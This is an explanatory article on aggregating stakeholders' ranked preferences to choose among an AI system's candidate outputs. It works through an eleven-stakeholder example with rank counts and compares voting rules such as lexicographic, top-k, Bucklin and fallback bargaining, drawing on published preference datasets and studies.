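# Choosing among an AI system's outputs by stakeholders' ranked preferences

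## What does it mean for an output to satisfy a first or second preference?

An AI system that answers questions or draws up plans can produce several outputs for the same request, and the people affected may disagree about which one it should give. One way to decide is to ask each person to rank the outputs from best to worst, then count how many people get their first choice from each output, how many get their second, and so on. This method belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes or preferences into one decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Its use on modern AI systems is recent. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human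 Feedback* that few researchers had connected the field with AI systems.

A dataset on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data, pairs each prompt with four responses. One response to the question of whether people should stop eating beef goes through the environmental, health and animal-welfare considerations and leaves the decision to the individual. Another answer might recommend giving up beef, and a third might defend eating it in moderation. A cattle farmer and an animal-welfare campaigner would probably rank these answers differently, even if both had their facts right. In an OpenAI study, each participant ranked four possible responses to a prompt by their own preference.

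A *candidate output* is one of the answers the system must choose among. A *stakeholder* is a person or group whose preferences over the outputs count. Who qualifies is open to dispute. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, include everyone the system affects, which can mean the public at large, but exclude the company that controls the system because it already decides how the system works. Conitzer and colleagues add that someone else may have to represent small children and animals.

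An *ordinal preference* ranks options from best to worst without measuring how much better one is than another. In the standard theory, this ranking must be complete, meaning that the stakeholder can compare any two outputs, and transitive, meaning that a stakeholder who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. *Indifference* is a judgment that two outputs are equally good. A stakeholder who has not read one of the outputs, or cannot decide, has not made that judgment, so their ranking is incomplete. The *profile* is the collection of all the stakeholders' preferences over one set of candidate outputs.

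An output satisfies a stakeholder's first preference if the stakeholder ranked it first, and their second preference if they ranked it second. The stakeholder may not be content with either output, since someone who dislikes all four answers about beef can still rank them.

### Eleven stakeholders and four outputs

Suppose that eleven stakeholders rank four outputs, A, B, C and D, without ties.

| Number of stakeholders | First | Second | Third | Last |
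|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | C | D | A |
| 2 | D | B | C | A |

The *rank counts* of an output are the numbers of stakeholders who place it first, second, third and last. Five stakeholders put A first and the other six put it last, so its rank counts are (5, 0, 0, 6). The group of five and the group of four both put C second, and the remaining two stakeholders put it third, so its rank counts are (0, 9, 2, 0).

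| Output | First places | Second places | Third places | Last places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Every row and every column adds up to eleven, because each stakeholder gives each output one place and fills each place once.

A has the most first places and the most last places. B has only one fewer first place than A. C has none, but nine of the eleven stakeholders rank it second. Nobody ranks B or C last. A will appeal to people who think favourites should weigh most, and C to people who want a result that most can live with.

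Counting alone cannot settle this, because the counts still need a rule that turns them into a choice, and reasonable rules disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give a small profile of 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods elect three different winners. (Later sections take up the rules that count first and later preferences, and what to do about an output that some stakeholders find unacceptable.)

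### What ranks leave out

It is tempting to ask how much the nine stakeholders like C. If they like it almost as much as their favourite, C looks like the obvious choice, and if they can barely tell it from their last choice, it looks like a poor one. The profile fits both cases. Say that every stakeholder values a first choice at 1 and a last choice at 0, and try two sets of values for the places in between:

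| Output | Total if second place is worth 0.9 and third 0.1 | Total if second place is worth 0.1 and third 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.45 |
| C | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| D | 2.4 | 2.2 |

C has the highest total in one column and the lowest in the other, though nobody has changed their ranking.

If stakeholders are asked for numbers instead, each will answer on their own scale. Suppose the five who favour A use units a tenth of the size, so that their first choice scores 10 and their second 9. They feel the same as before, but in the first column A now totals 50 and C 48.8, so A wins. Rank counts stay the same whatever scale each stakeholder uses, provided the order doesn't change.

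The economist Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory in the 1950s, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning." On his view, statements about a person's utility (a number for how well an outcome serves them) are meaningful only when they compare two outcomes for that same person. Amartya Sen, another economist, disagreed. He argued that rankings may be enough for a vote, but that a planner judging which outcome is better for society may need more, such as measures of welfare that can be compared across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction, on the practical ground that an election often has no way to collect more than a ranking from voters. Choosing an AI output from submitted rankings looks more like a vote. It comes closer to the planner's case when the output is, say, a plan for rationing medical treatment, where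 what happens to each person matters more than how they ranked the options.

Ranks also have a theoretical limitation. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive collective order while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it orders any two options only by how people order those two, and it does not let one person's preferences always decide the result. Almost all familiar voting methods that use rankings violate the condition about pairs. If welfare can be compared between people, some methods meet all the conditions. Philosophers still disagree about how much that proves. According to *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023), the claim that social choice needs such comparisons is plainly false on a narrow reading but fits the present state of the field rather well on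 a broader one.

Losing information about the strength of preferences can matter a great deal in AI systems. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two models on three prompts. One model wins on one prompt by removing a dangerous medical error, and the other wins on two prompts by improving style. The second model has more wins, even though the medical fix might be worth 100 and each style improvement 0.2. To measure such differences, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better of two responses, and collected over 25,000 answers. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than plain comparison. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error about 56 per cent lower than that of a model trained only on the comparisons.

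This is decent evidence that people can report how strongly they prefer something, but weaker evidence that those reports can be compared across the eleven stakeholders. Whitfill and Slocum aim to serve only the developer's preference and say they are not aggregating across people. They also divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, which puts everyone on a common scale by assumption. Among real stakeholders, a rich person can also offer more than a poor one for the same improvement.

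A full ranking doesn't measure the strength of preferences, but it contains more information than the feedback developers usually collect, in which a person picks one of two responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with a single comparison from each person, a population that is indifferent between the responses looks the same as one evenly split between strong and opposite preferences, because each response wins half the time in both cases. A ballot that allowed "equally good" would distinguish the two, though it still would not measure how strong the opposing preferences were.

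Rank counts also ignore that some of the eleven may have much more at stake than others. For a choice between two options, a result in the literature shows that total utility is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what that person stands to gain or lose. But setting these weights requires comparing stakes between people, which ranks were meant to avoid.

### An AI system as a voting rule

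Bachmann and colleagues put the whole arrangement into one formula:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

Here f is the AI system, X is the request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the outcome that the system returns. For a fixed request, f takes the stakeholders' preferences and picks an outcome. Theorists call this a social choice function, or voting rule, with stakeholders as the voters and possible outcomes as the candidates. In the example, X is the request that led to the four outputs, P₁ to P₁₁ are the eleven rankings, and Y is A, B, C or D.

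Bachmann and colleagues give a messier example that is probably closer to practice, in which a chatbot helps secondary-school students find university programmes. The educational authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to include scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want their own agenda to feature prominently. A student asks what to study if they like playing and thinking about video games, and the chatbot might reply with the top three computer science degrees in the country. None of these stakeholders has ranked anything. Bachmann and colleagues assume that a stated preference will usually be much simpler than a ranking, such as a sentence or a few labelled comparisons, and that developers will need another method to work out which of two replies a stakeholder would prefer. They could use a model that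 scores replies on a stakeholder's behalf, since replies can be ordered by score, possibly with ties.

The task puts hard limits on what the system can return, and stakeholders may not know those limits, so the model allows for the possibility that no stakeholder's favourite outcome is feasible. A university might most want a reply about its own courses, but if it teaches nothing related to games, no honest answer to this student can give it that. In the eleven-stakeholder example, "first" therefore means first among A, B, C and D. The five who ranked A first may have wanted something else that the system never offered or could not have produced.

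Even a system that ignores the stakeholders fits the formula. Bachmann and colleagues remark that many current systems do ignore them, which they liken to an extreme form of dictatorship. Describing an AI system as a social choice function is therefore no evidence that its outputs reflect anyone's preferences, but the description does provide a set of tests. One is to run the system with and without the stakeholders' input. If everyone prefers the reply produced without it, something has gone wrong. The paper is conceptual and does not try the tests on a working system.

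### Selecting an output, training a model and serving each user separately

Preferences can also enter much earlier, when a developer trains the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual procedure, people judge sample responses, the developer fits a reward model that predicts those judgments as a score, and the AI system learns to produce responses that score well. Conitzer and colleagues propose adding a voting step, in which several people rank the same responses, a rule merges their rankings into one, and the developer trains the reward model on the merged ranking. The people who ranked the responses then influence later answers only indirectly. Halpern and colleagues observe that the reward model has to extend their judgments to responses, prompts and people not in its training data, and that even a reward model that accounts for everyone's preferences well may not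 produce a system that does. When the eleven stakeholders rank the actual outputs from which the system will select, the selection uses their rankings directly and doesn't depend on either of these steps.

Conitzer and colleagues also sketch a way to select responses without this training. For each prompt, the system generates many candidate responses, a second model predicts how a representative sample of stakeholders would rate each one, and a voting rule picks the response to return. Using predictions instead of asking people is understandable. Bachmann and colleagues think it is typically infeasible to run complex collective decisions while a system is in use, and would rather have the public settle general principles in advance. That seems right for a chatbot that answers millions of messages, but less convincing for a single plan that will bind a town for ten years, since asking eleven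 representatives to read four drafts takes only modest effort.

A collective choice is often unnecessary. If each stakeholder can have a separate answer, the system can give A to five of them, B to four and D to two. All eleven then get their first preference, and nobody gets C. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner party that splits up and goes to different restaurants. But the party may have wanted to eat together, and some outputs, such as a policy or a public statement, have to be the same for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues mention a national government that wants one system for all its citizens, and they worry that separate systems built for separate groups could conflict.

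A system can also compromise by choosing among answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the profile, by combining several winning answers into one list, or by taking turns. Bachmann and colleagues raise the question of fairness over time, meaning whether a series of decisions keeps disregarding the same people. If the eleven stakeholders had the same profile on every request and the system always returned A, the same six would get their last choice every time.

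## Where do stakeholders' rankings come from?

The example assumed eleven rankings. A developer who wants real ones can ask stakeholders to rank the outputs, or can estimate their rankings from other answers they have given. Such an estimate is called a *predicted ranking*.

### Asking people to rank responses

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them between five and twenty prompts on topics where people's values differ. In one prompt, a user asked whether universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Each prompt came with four responses. OpenAI generated three of them to cover different realistic opinions about the best answer, and took the fourth from GPT-4o, one of its chat models. Because OpenAI deliberately varied the responses, they probably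 differed more than four drafts from an ordinary chatbot would have.

Participants could first flag any response as unacceptable and give a reason. They then ranked the four responses by their own preference, explained the ranking, and ranked them again by what would be best for the world. They could declare ties, and the published rankings include entries such as A>B>C=D. The data cover 1,078 prompts and 18,384 assessments by 1,012 people, or about 17 people per prompt. In 4,901 of the assessments, the participant flagged at least one response as unacceptable, and researchers have since tried veto rules on these data. The median task took about 22 minutes, including the written explanations, and OpenAI paid $30 for each prompt after the first five.

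OpenAI recruited 1,012 participants through an online platform and required them to read English. Of these, 362 lived in the United States, 142 in Mexico and 136 in South Africa, but only 38 in India and ten in Japan. In 41 per cent of assessments, the participant reported being not at all likely to ask a chatbot that question. Such participants can still have a stake in what a chatbot tells others, for example about immigration. But the answer matters more to a parent who wants help talking to a child about being gay than to a stranger paid to rank it.

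### For oneself or for the world

Fourteen participants ranked four answers to the question about beef. One is the answer that weighs the considerations, one defends free choice, one defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and one tells people to stop eating it. The table shows how many participants put each answer first.

| Answer | First by own preference | First as best for the world |
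|---|---|---|
| Weighs the considerations | 7 | 8 |
| Defends free choice | 5 | 3 |
| Defends beef as heritage | 1 | 0 |
| Tells people to stop | 0 | 0 |
| Tie for first place | 1 | 3 |

The same answer leads in both columns, so the wording of the question would not have changed the winner, but it did change six of the fourteen rankings. One participant put the heritage answer first by personal preference and last for the world, reasoning that it had nothing to do with giving up meat. Four of the personal rankings contain ties, compared with seven of the rankings for the world. One prompt is weak evidence, but a change this large could decide the result when two answers are closer together.

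*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes elicited preferences, which are whatever a particular method collects, from all-things-considered preferences, which include social and moral concerns. Counting everyone equally is natural when people report their tastes, but the paper argues that it looks less appropriate when they report judgments that take law and morality into account. In a dispute about copying, for instance, we might want to let the copyright holders block an option that the majority prefers. A developer therefore has to decide what the ranking is for before writing the question. It would be a mistake to collect personal favourites and then present the winner as the public's view of what is right.

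### One predicted ranking for the whole crowd

OpenAI also compared people's rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same four responses according to the Spec. Participants did not review the Spec themselves. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

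OpenAI does not define agreement, so the 80 per cent is hard to interpret. It could be the share of response pairs that a participant and the ranker put in the same order, where random guessing would score 50 per cent, or the share of cases in which they ranked all four responses identically, where guessing would score about 4 per cent. The first seems much more likely. OpenAI also warns that the ranker's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from what the model had already learned about people's tastes.

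In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to predict rankings from people's reasons. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each participant saw six criteria that a response might meet, rated each one from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. For the question about basic income, people wanted evidence from real trials and did not want the model to hint that poorer people are lazy. After cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained.

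A response earns a contribution from every criterion it meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Hitzig and colleagues add up these contributions and divide by the highest achievable total. Using the fourth root of the number of raters gives widely rated criteria more weight, but that weight grows slowly. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 10. Nobody else saw or rated the criteria that participants wrote in, so a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 also contributes 10. A single determined participant can therefore have a lot of influence on a prompt. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which counts how many a response meets.

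They then tested the scores on new responses. For 140 prompts, they took the response that the crowd had ranked highest and had a language model write two new versions of it, one meant to meet more of the criteria and one meant only to be clearer and more helpful. Then 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked the three versions. Of any two versions, the one a participant preferred had the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time. When the scores were close, they predicted the preference only slightly better than chance.

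The scores predicted the crowd's ranking better than they predicted individuals' rankings. To get the crowd's order, Hitzig and colleagues sorted the versions by the average position participants gave them. The full scores put 75 per cent of pairs in that order, and the short version of the scores 76 per cent. On the original four responses the figures were only 61 and 58 per cent, even though participants had written and rated the criteria after reading those responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets are hard to compare. The new set may have been easier partly because one version had been rewritten to fit the criteria.

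A model can predict the crowd's order well but its members' rankings poorly, as the example of the eleven stakeholders shows. The outputs' average positions are 2.09 for B, 2.18 for C, 2.64 for A and 3.09 for D, so the crowd's order is B C A D. None of the eleven holds that order. Each stakeholder's ranking contains six pairwise comparisons, for a total of 66. A model that predicted the crowd's order perfectly would get 41 of them right, or 62 per cent. If the developer used that order as everyone's predicted ranking, B would receive all eleven first places instead of four.

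The recent CoVal results are much stronger evidence about predicting a crowd's preferences than a particular person's, because the published scores use participants' average ratings of the criteria. The data also include each participant's own ratings, so they could be used to test predictions for individuals.

### Learning each person's preferences

An earlier system did model people one by one. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used data from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should sacrifice. The data included over 18 million choices from 1.3 million people, with 13 choices per session.

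They described each possible outcome by 23 numbers, which record such things as how many women, athletes or dogs would die, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The model gives every voter a weight for each of these features. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up produces that voter's score for an outcome. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

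P(voter i prefers x to z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

Here βᵢ is the voter's list of weights, x and z are the features of the two outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 84 per cent. The learning step finds the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable. With these weights, the system can rank outcomes the voter never saw.

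Next, the system combines the voters' models. A car with failed brakes has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged all the weights in advance into a single list. For each new case, this averaged model implies a spread of possible rankings, and a voting rule picks a winner from them. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that under many common rules, the option with the highest score under the averaged weights wins or ties for first. These include the rule that counts first places, the rule that adds later places until an option has majority support (the Bucklin rule), and the rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it (the Borda count). The car therefore only has to calculate the scores and take the highest.

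Averaging is convenient, but it removes much of the disagreement that a voting rule would have to settle. Among the eleven stakeholders, A has the most first places but B has the best average position, because five stakeholders strongly favour A and the other six rank it last. An averaged model replaces these groups with one typical voter, plus some random variation, so the same output is the favourite by every count.

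Noothigattu and colleagues could test the learning step only on simulated voters, because nobody knows what the real 1.3 million would choose in a new case. They simulated 20 voters and cases with five options. With 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models chose the same winner as the voters' true preferences in 84.3 per cent of cases, and with 100 comparisons they did so in 92.4 per cent. The real voters had supplied only about 14 comparisons each. On the real data, the averaging step rarely changed the winner. The averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

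Better data are possible when the voters are few and care about the result. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared organisations that might receive a donation. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models trained on their answers predicted comparisons with about 90 per cent accuracy. Unlike the Moral Machine voters, who were whoever visited the website, these people had a direct stake in the decision. Later systems also use predicted rankings, including the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups to agree on.

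### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) objected to the averaging step. They imagined a majority and a minority, each with a single list of weights shared by all its members, and looked only at the cases where the two groups disagree. A minority of 30 per cent wins fewer than 30 per cent of these disputes, and its share shrinks as the disagreement grows.

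The reason is geometrical. Think of each list of weights as an arrow, so that the angle between two arrows measures how far the groups disagree. Two arrows at an angle of θ degrees put a share (180 − θ)/180 of random pairs in the same order. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, averaging cancels most of both, and what remains points the majority's way. Working through the model for a 30 per cent minority gives these figures:

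| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 170° | 4% |

Real groups are never this uniform. Feffer and colleagues assumed uniformity to simplify the analysis, and they argue that the problem remains when members of a group differ. As an alternative, they discuss using the preferences of one person picked at random. The minority then wins 30 per cent of disputes on average, but the result depends heavily on who is picked, and people may not want a stranger's preferences to settle how every car behaves.

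In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) offer a reply that keeps a single list of weights. They replace the ordinary average with the *angular mean*, the direction with the smallest total squared angle to the voters' arrows, counting each group by its size. With a 70 per cent majority and a 30 per cent minority, it lies 30 per cent of the way round from the majority's arrow to the minority's. The minority then wins 30 per cent of disputes, unless the two arrows are exactly opposite, which makes the direction between them ambiguous. For any number of groups, Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean agrees with each group, over the long run, on a share of comparisons at least as large as the group's share of voters. The proof assumes that the options' features are spread evenly in every direction, and it leaves out special cases such as exact opposites.

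This guarantee is easier to meet than the standard Feffer and colleagues intended, because it also counts the comparisons on which everyone agrees. When the groups are 120 degrees apart, the ordinary average matches the 30 per cent minority on 47 per cent of all comparisons. That easily meets the guarantee, even though the average matches the minority on only 21 per cent of the comparisons where the groups disagree. The ordinary average fails when the groups are close to opposite.

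On three real datasets, one of them from Moral Machine, Baharav and colleagues found that people's weights were similar enough for every method to pass easily. This fits the small loss from averaging that Noothigattu and colleagues had measured. The methods performed differently only after Baharav and colleagues restricted the data to create more disagreement, and then the angular mean did substantially better than the ordinary average. So the objection is sound, but its importance depends on how divided the stakeholders are, which a developer should check before averaging.

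A system can also keep the individual predictions and share out the decisions over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tried five rules of this type on predicted Moral Machine votes. The rules spread satisfaction more evenly than a single model trained on everybody's choices. In 84 per cent of rounds, the single model chose the option with the most approvals, as approval voting would, which suggests that it leaned towards the majority.

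Both remedies work only over a series of decisions. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed list of weights can guarantee every group its share within each batch of options. When eleven stakeholders choose one output once, they can't divide it among themselves, so some will lose however good the averaging is.

### How a prediction error changes the winner

Suppose a model predicts the rankings of all eleven stakeholders and gets ten of them right. For the eleventh, one of the five who rank the outputs A C B D, it predicts B A C D. It still gets 64 of the 66 pairwise comparisons right, an accuracy of 97 per cent. But B now has five first places and A has four, so a count of first places selects B instead of A.

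Suppose that another model swaps the third and last places in every ranking. It makes eleven mistakes and its accuracy falls to 83 per cent, but A still has five first places and wins the count of first places. Accuracy on pairs therefore doesn't reliably show whether the system will select the right output. A better test is to compare the winners, as Noothigattu and colleagues did with their simulated voters.

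Noothigattu and colleagues expect that combining individual models will cancel out much of their noise. That is plausible for random mistakes among a million voters with a clear favourite, but eleven voters are too few to rely on it. Mistakes that all go the same way do not cancel in a group of any size. For example, a model that predicted every farmer would defend beef would be wrong about the farmers who dissent, however many farmers were included.

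*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) raises the same worry in a study with real participants. They varied a good deal in how they decided who should receive a kidney, and the models of individual participants were inaccurate. The paper argues that combining inaccurate models cannot represent the population. It suggests talking with participants, perhaps in citizens' assemblies, because discussion brings out parts of their reasoning that surveys often miss. With only eleven stakeholders, a developer could also show each of them their predicted ranking and ask them to correct it before the count.

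## How do rules that count first and later preferences choose an output?

One kind of rule chooses the output that the most stakeholders rank first, and uses later places only to break ties. Another counts first places as support, then first or second places, and so on, until enough stakeholders support some output. In the example, the first rule chooses A, which has the most first places, while the second chooses C, which has much more support once second places count.

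### Comparing first places, then second

The *lexicographic rank rule* works like a dictionary, which orders words by their first letter and uses the second letter only when the first letters match:

1. Count each output's first places. If one output has the most, select it.
2. If several outputs tie for the most, drop the others and compare the second places of those that tied.
3. Go on to third places and below until one output remains or the ranks run out.

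In the example, A has the most first places (five), so the rule selects A at step 1 without counting C's nine second places.

Olympic medal tables use the same method. Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019), in *How should we score athletes and candidates*, recount that Bernie Ecclestone, the former head of Formula One, wanted to rank drivers this way because he disliked the idea of a champion who had not won a race. Ordinary points systems can produce such a champion. Emilio Alzamora won the 1999 125cc motorcycle championship by one point without winning any of its sixteen races, while two rivals, Melandri and Azuma, won five each. The lexicographic rule would have eliminated Alzamora at step 1 and given Melandri the title at step 2, because he had two second places and Azuma had none.

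Kondratev and colleagues prove that this rule is the only one meeting two conditions among rules that award points by position, with further sets of points to break ties if necessary. The first is that an output ranked first by more than half the stakeholders always wins. The second is that removing an output everyone ranked first leaves the order of the others unchanged. If a developer finds a factual error in the unanimous favourite, the second condition means the runner-up can replace it without a recount.

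That convenience disappears when the favourite is not unanimous. The rule orders the four outputs A, B, D, C, but if a developer has to withdraw A, the rule selects C, which it had put last, rather than B. The five stakeholders who favoured A have C as their next choice, so C now has five first places, B has four and D has two. A developer who withdraws an output should therefore recount the rankings without it.

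### The same rule as a points system

Points can reproduce the lexicographic rule exactly if they fall steeply enough from one rank to the next. With n stakeholders and m outputs, rank k needs a weight of

(n + 1)^(m − k)

With eleven stakeholders and four outputs, a first place is worth 12³ = 1,728 points, a second place 144, a third place 12 and a last place 1. Output A, which five stakeholders rank first and six rank last, gets 5 × 1,728 + 6 × 1 = 8,646 points.

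These weights work because a rank count can never exceed eleven, so the counts can be the digits of a number in base 12. A's rank counts are (5, 0, 0, 6), so its total is 5006 in base 12. B's total is 4250, D's is 2045 and C's is 0920. The larger of two such numbers has the larger digit at the first position where they differ, which is the same comparison the lexicographic rule uses. One first place outweighs all the lower places the stakeholders could give, since even eleven second places add up to only 1,584 points.

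A can win with much gentler weights. The table shows what happens when each place is worth two, four or twelve times the next.

| Output | Weights 8, 4, 2, 1 | Weights 64, 16, 4, 1 | Weights 1,728, 144, 12, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 326 | 8,646 |
| B | 50 | 308 | 7,260 |
| C | 40 | 152 | 1,320 |
| D | 29 | 149 | 3,509 |

B wins with a factor of two, A wins with a factor of four, and they tie on 141 points with a factor of three. Kondratev and colleagues study this family of geometric weights. The lexicographic rule is its limit as the factor grows, and a factor of one corresponds to the Borda count, which the next section covers. Someone who wants first places to count for more without always outweighing lower places can choose a factor in between, though they have to justify their choice.

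In software, comparing the counts directly is safer. With 1,000 stakeholders and ten outputs, a first place would be worth 1,001⁹ points, a number with 28 digits. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so rounding could erase the contribution of the lower ranks.

### When people can receive different things

*Rank-Maximal Matchings*, by Irving, Kavitha and colleagues, applies a similar principle to applicants who compete for separate posts and rank them. Each applicant can take at most one post, and each post can go to at most one applicant. A *rank-maximal* matching gives as many applicants as possible their first choice, then, without reducing that number, gives as many as possible their second choice, and so on.

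Suppose three stakeholders will each take on a different one of four projects, A, B, C and D. Two of them rank the projects A C B D and the third ranks them B C D A. One of the first two gets A, the other gets C and the third gets B, so two people have their first choice and one has their second. If the three have to share a single project, the lexicographic rule selects A. Two people still get their first choice, but the third gets their last.

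The principle is easier to defend when applicants receive separate posts than when stakeholders share one output. Giving an applicant their favourite post takes only that post away from the others, who may not have wanted it, whereas choosing one stakeholder's favourite output means all the others get it too. A good argument for rank-maximal matching therefore doesn't by itself justify selecting A.

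Matching people to posts is also harder to compute than choosing one shared output, where the system only has to compare one list of counts per output. Eleven people can fill eleven posts in almost 40 million ways, so Irving and colleagues had to design an algorithm that finds the best matching without listing them all. Michail's *Reducing Rank-Maximal to Maximum Weight Matching* converts the task into maximising a total weight, much as the points above do for a single output.

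### Counting the top k places

In *top-k counting*, each stakeholder supports the outputs in their first k places, and the output with the most supporters wins. The running totals for the example are:

| Output | First place | Top two | Top three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

A wins if k is one, C wins if k is two, and B and C tie if k is three. Merlin, Özkal Sanver and Sanver (2018), in *Compromise Rules Revisited*, describe this as a trade-off between the quality and the quantity of support. C gains nine supporters in the second column, but all nine rank it only second.

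A fixed k is crude because it can let later preferences override a large majority of first preferences. Suppose ten of eleven stakeholders rank A first and B second, and the eleventh ranks B first and A third. Top-two counting selects B by eleven to ten, even though ten people prefer A and may prefer it strongly. A already has a large majority of first places, so there is no need to count second places. This suggests letting the rankings determine how far down to count.

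### Lowering the accepted rank

Several well-known rules do this. They set a *quota*, the number of stakeholders whose support is enough, and then go down the ranks together:

1. Count the stakeholders who put each output first.
2. If no output has reached the quota, include the next rank and count again.
3. As soon as at least one output reaches the quota, stop. If several have reached it, select the one with the most supporters at that depth.

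The *Bucklin rule* sets the quota at more than half, which is six of the eleven stakeholders. No output has six first places. When second places are included, B has six supporters and C has nine, so both reach the quota and C wins because it has more. The rule is named after James W. Bucklin. According to *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2011), Grand Junction, Colorado, used it from 1909 to 1922, and many other American cities adopted a version in which voters could also disapprove of candidates.

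Some writers use a simplified Bucklin rule that skips the last step. It stops at the same depth but declares every output that has reached the quota a winner. In the example, this leaves B and C tied although C has three more supporters. The full rule is more useful for a system that has to return one output.

The economist Murat Sertel proposed the *majoritarian compromise* in 1986. It follows the same steps but counts half the voters as a majority (Diss, Gassi and Moyouwou, 2022, *Social acceptability and the majoritarian compromise rule*). This makes no difference when the number of stakeholders is odd, so the majoritarian compromise also selects C.

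When the number of voters is even, the result can depend on whether a candidate needs half of them or more than half. Diss and colleagues give an example with four voters, whose rankings are a b c d, c a b d, b d a c and b a d c. Two of the four put b first, which is enough for the majoritarian compromise to select b. The Bucklin rule requires three supporters, so it also counts second places, which gives a and b three each. A developer with an even number of stakeholders therefore has to decide whether half is enough.

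*Fallback bargaining* usually sets the quota at all participants. *Fallback Bargaining* (Brams and Kilgour, 2001) describes the method for negotiators, who start with their first choices and fall back in step to less preferred ones until they find an option they all agree on. In the example, no output is in the top two of all eleven stakeholders. B and C are both in everyone's top three, so they tie.

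Brams and Kilgour also allow quotas below unanimity, which makes the other rules special cases. In the table below, the third column shows how deep the count goes in the example. The last column shows the deepest it could have to go when eleven stakeholders rank four outputs, calculated with a formula from Merlin and colleagues.

| Quota | Selected output | Depth in the example | Greatest depth ever needed |
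|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | A | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | C | 2 | 2 |
| 7 to 9 | C | 2 | 3 |
| 10 or 11 | B and C tied | 3 | 4 |

The last column follows from counting places. Eleven stakeholders fill 22 first and second places between them. Even if they spread these as evenly as possible over four outputs, some output gets six, so a quota of six never requires third places. The 33 places in the top three guarantee some output nine supporters, but not ten. With a quota of ten or eleven, the count may therefore have to include last places, which give every output all eleven supporters, so all four tie.

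None of these quotas selects an output that everyone likes less than the same other output. If all eleven preferred B to D, everyone who had D within the accepted depth would have had B there one step earlier, so B would have reached the quota before D.

### A's six last places

A is a hard test for any of these rules, because more than half the stakeholders put it last.

The case for selecting A is that favourites deserve priority, and no other output gives five people their first choice. This matters a great deal if a second choice is worth little more than a last one. In the first section, A had the highest total when a second place was worth only 0.1. Some decisions may be like this. For example, a family choosing an inscription for a memorial might find that one wording moves them and the rest are about equally flat.

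But the lexicographic rule gives favourites this priority whether or not people feel that way. Borda pointed out in the eighteenth century that a count of first places can elect the option that a majority ranks last. Merlin and colleagues give an extreme case with five candidates, where the winner has 21 per cent of the first places and the other 79 per cent of voters put it last. Kondratev and colleagues think such a result may be fine in sport, since a sprinter with three false starts and one world record is still the fastest runner. They find it much harder to accept in politics, or in a system that recommends a film to a group of friends. An AI output that eleven people have to share seems more like the film. A has only one more first place than B, which seems too small an advantage when six people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

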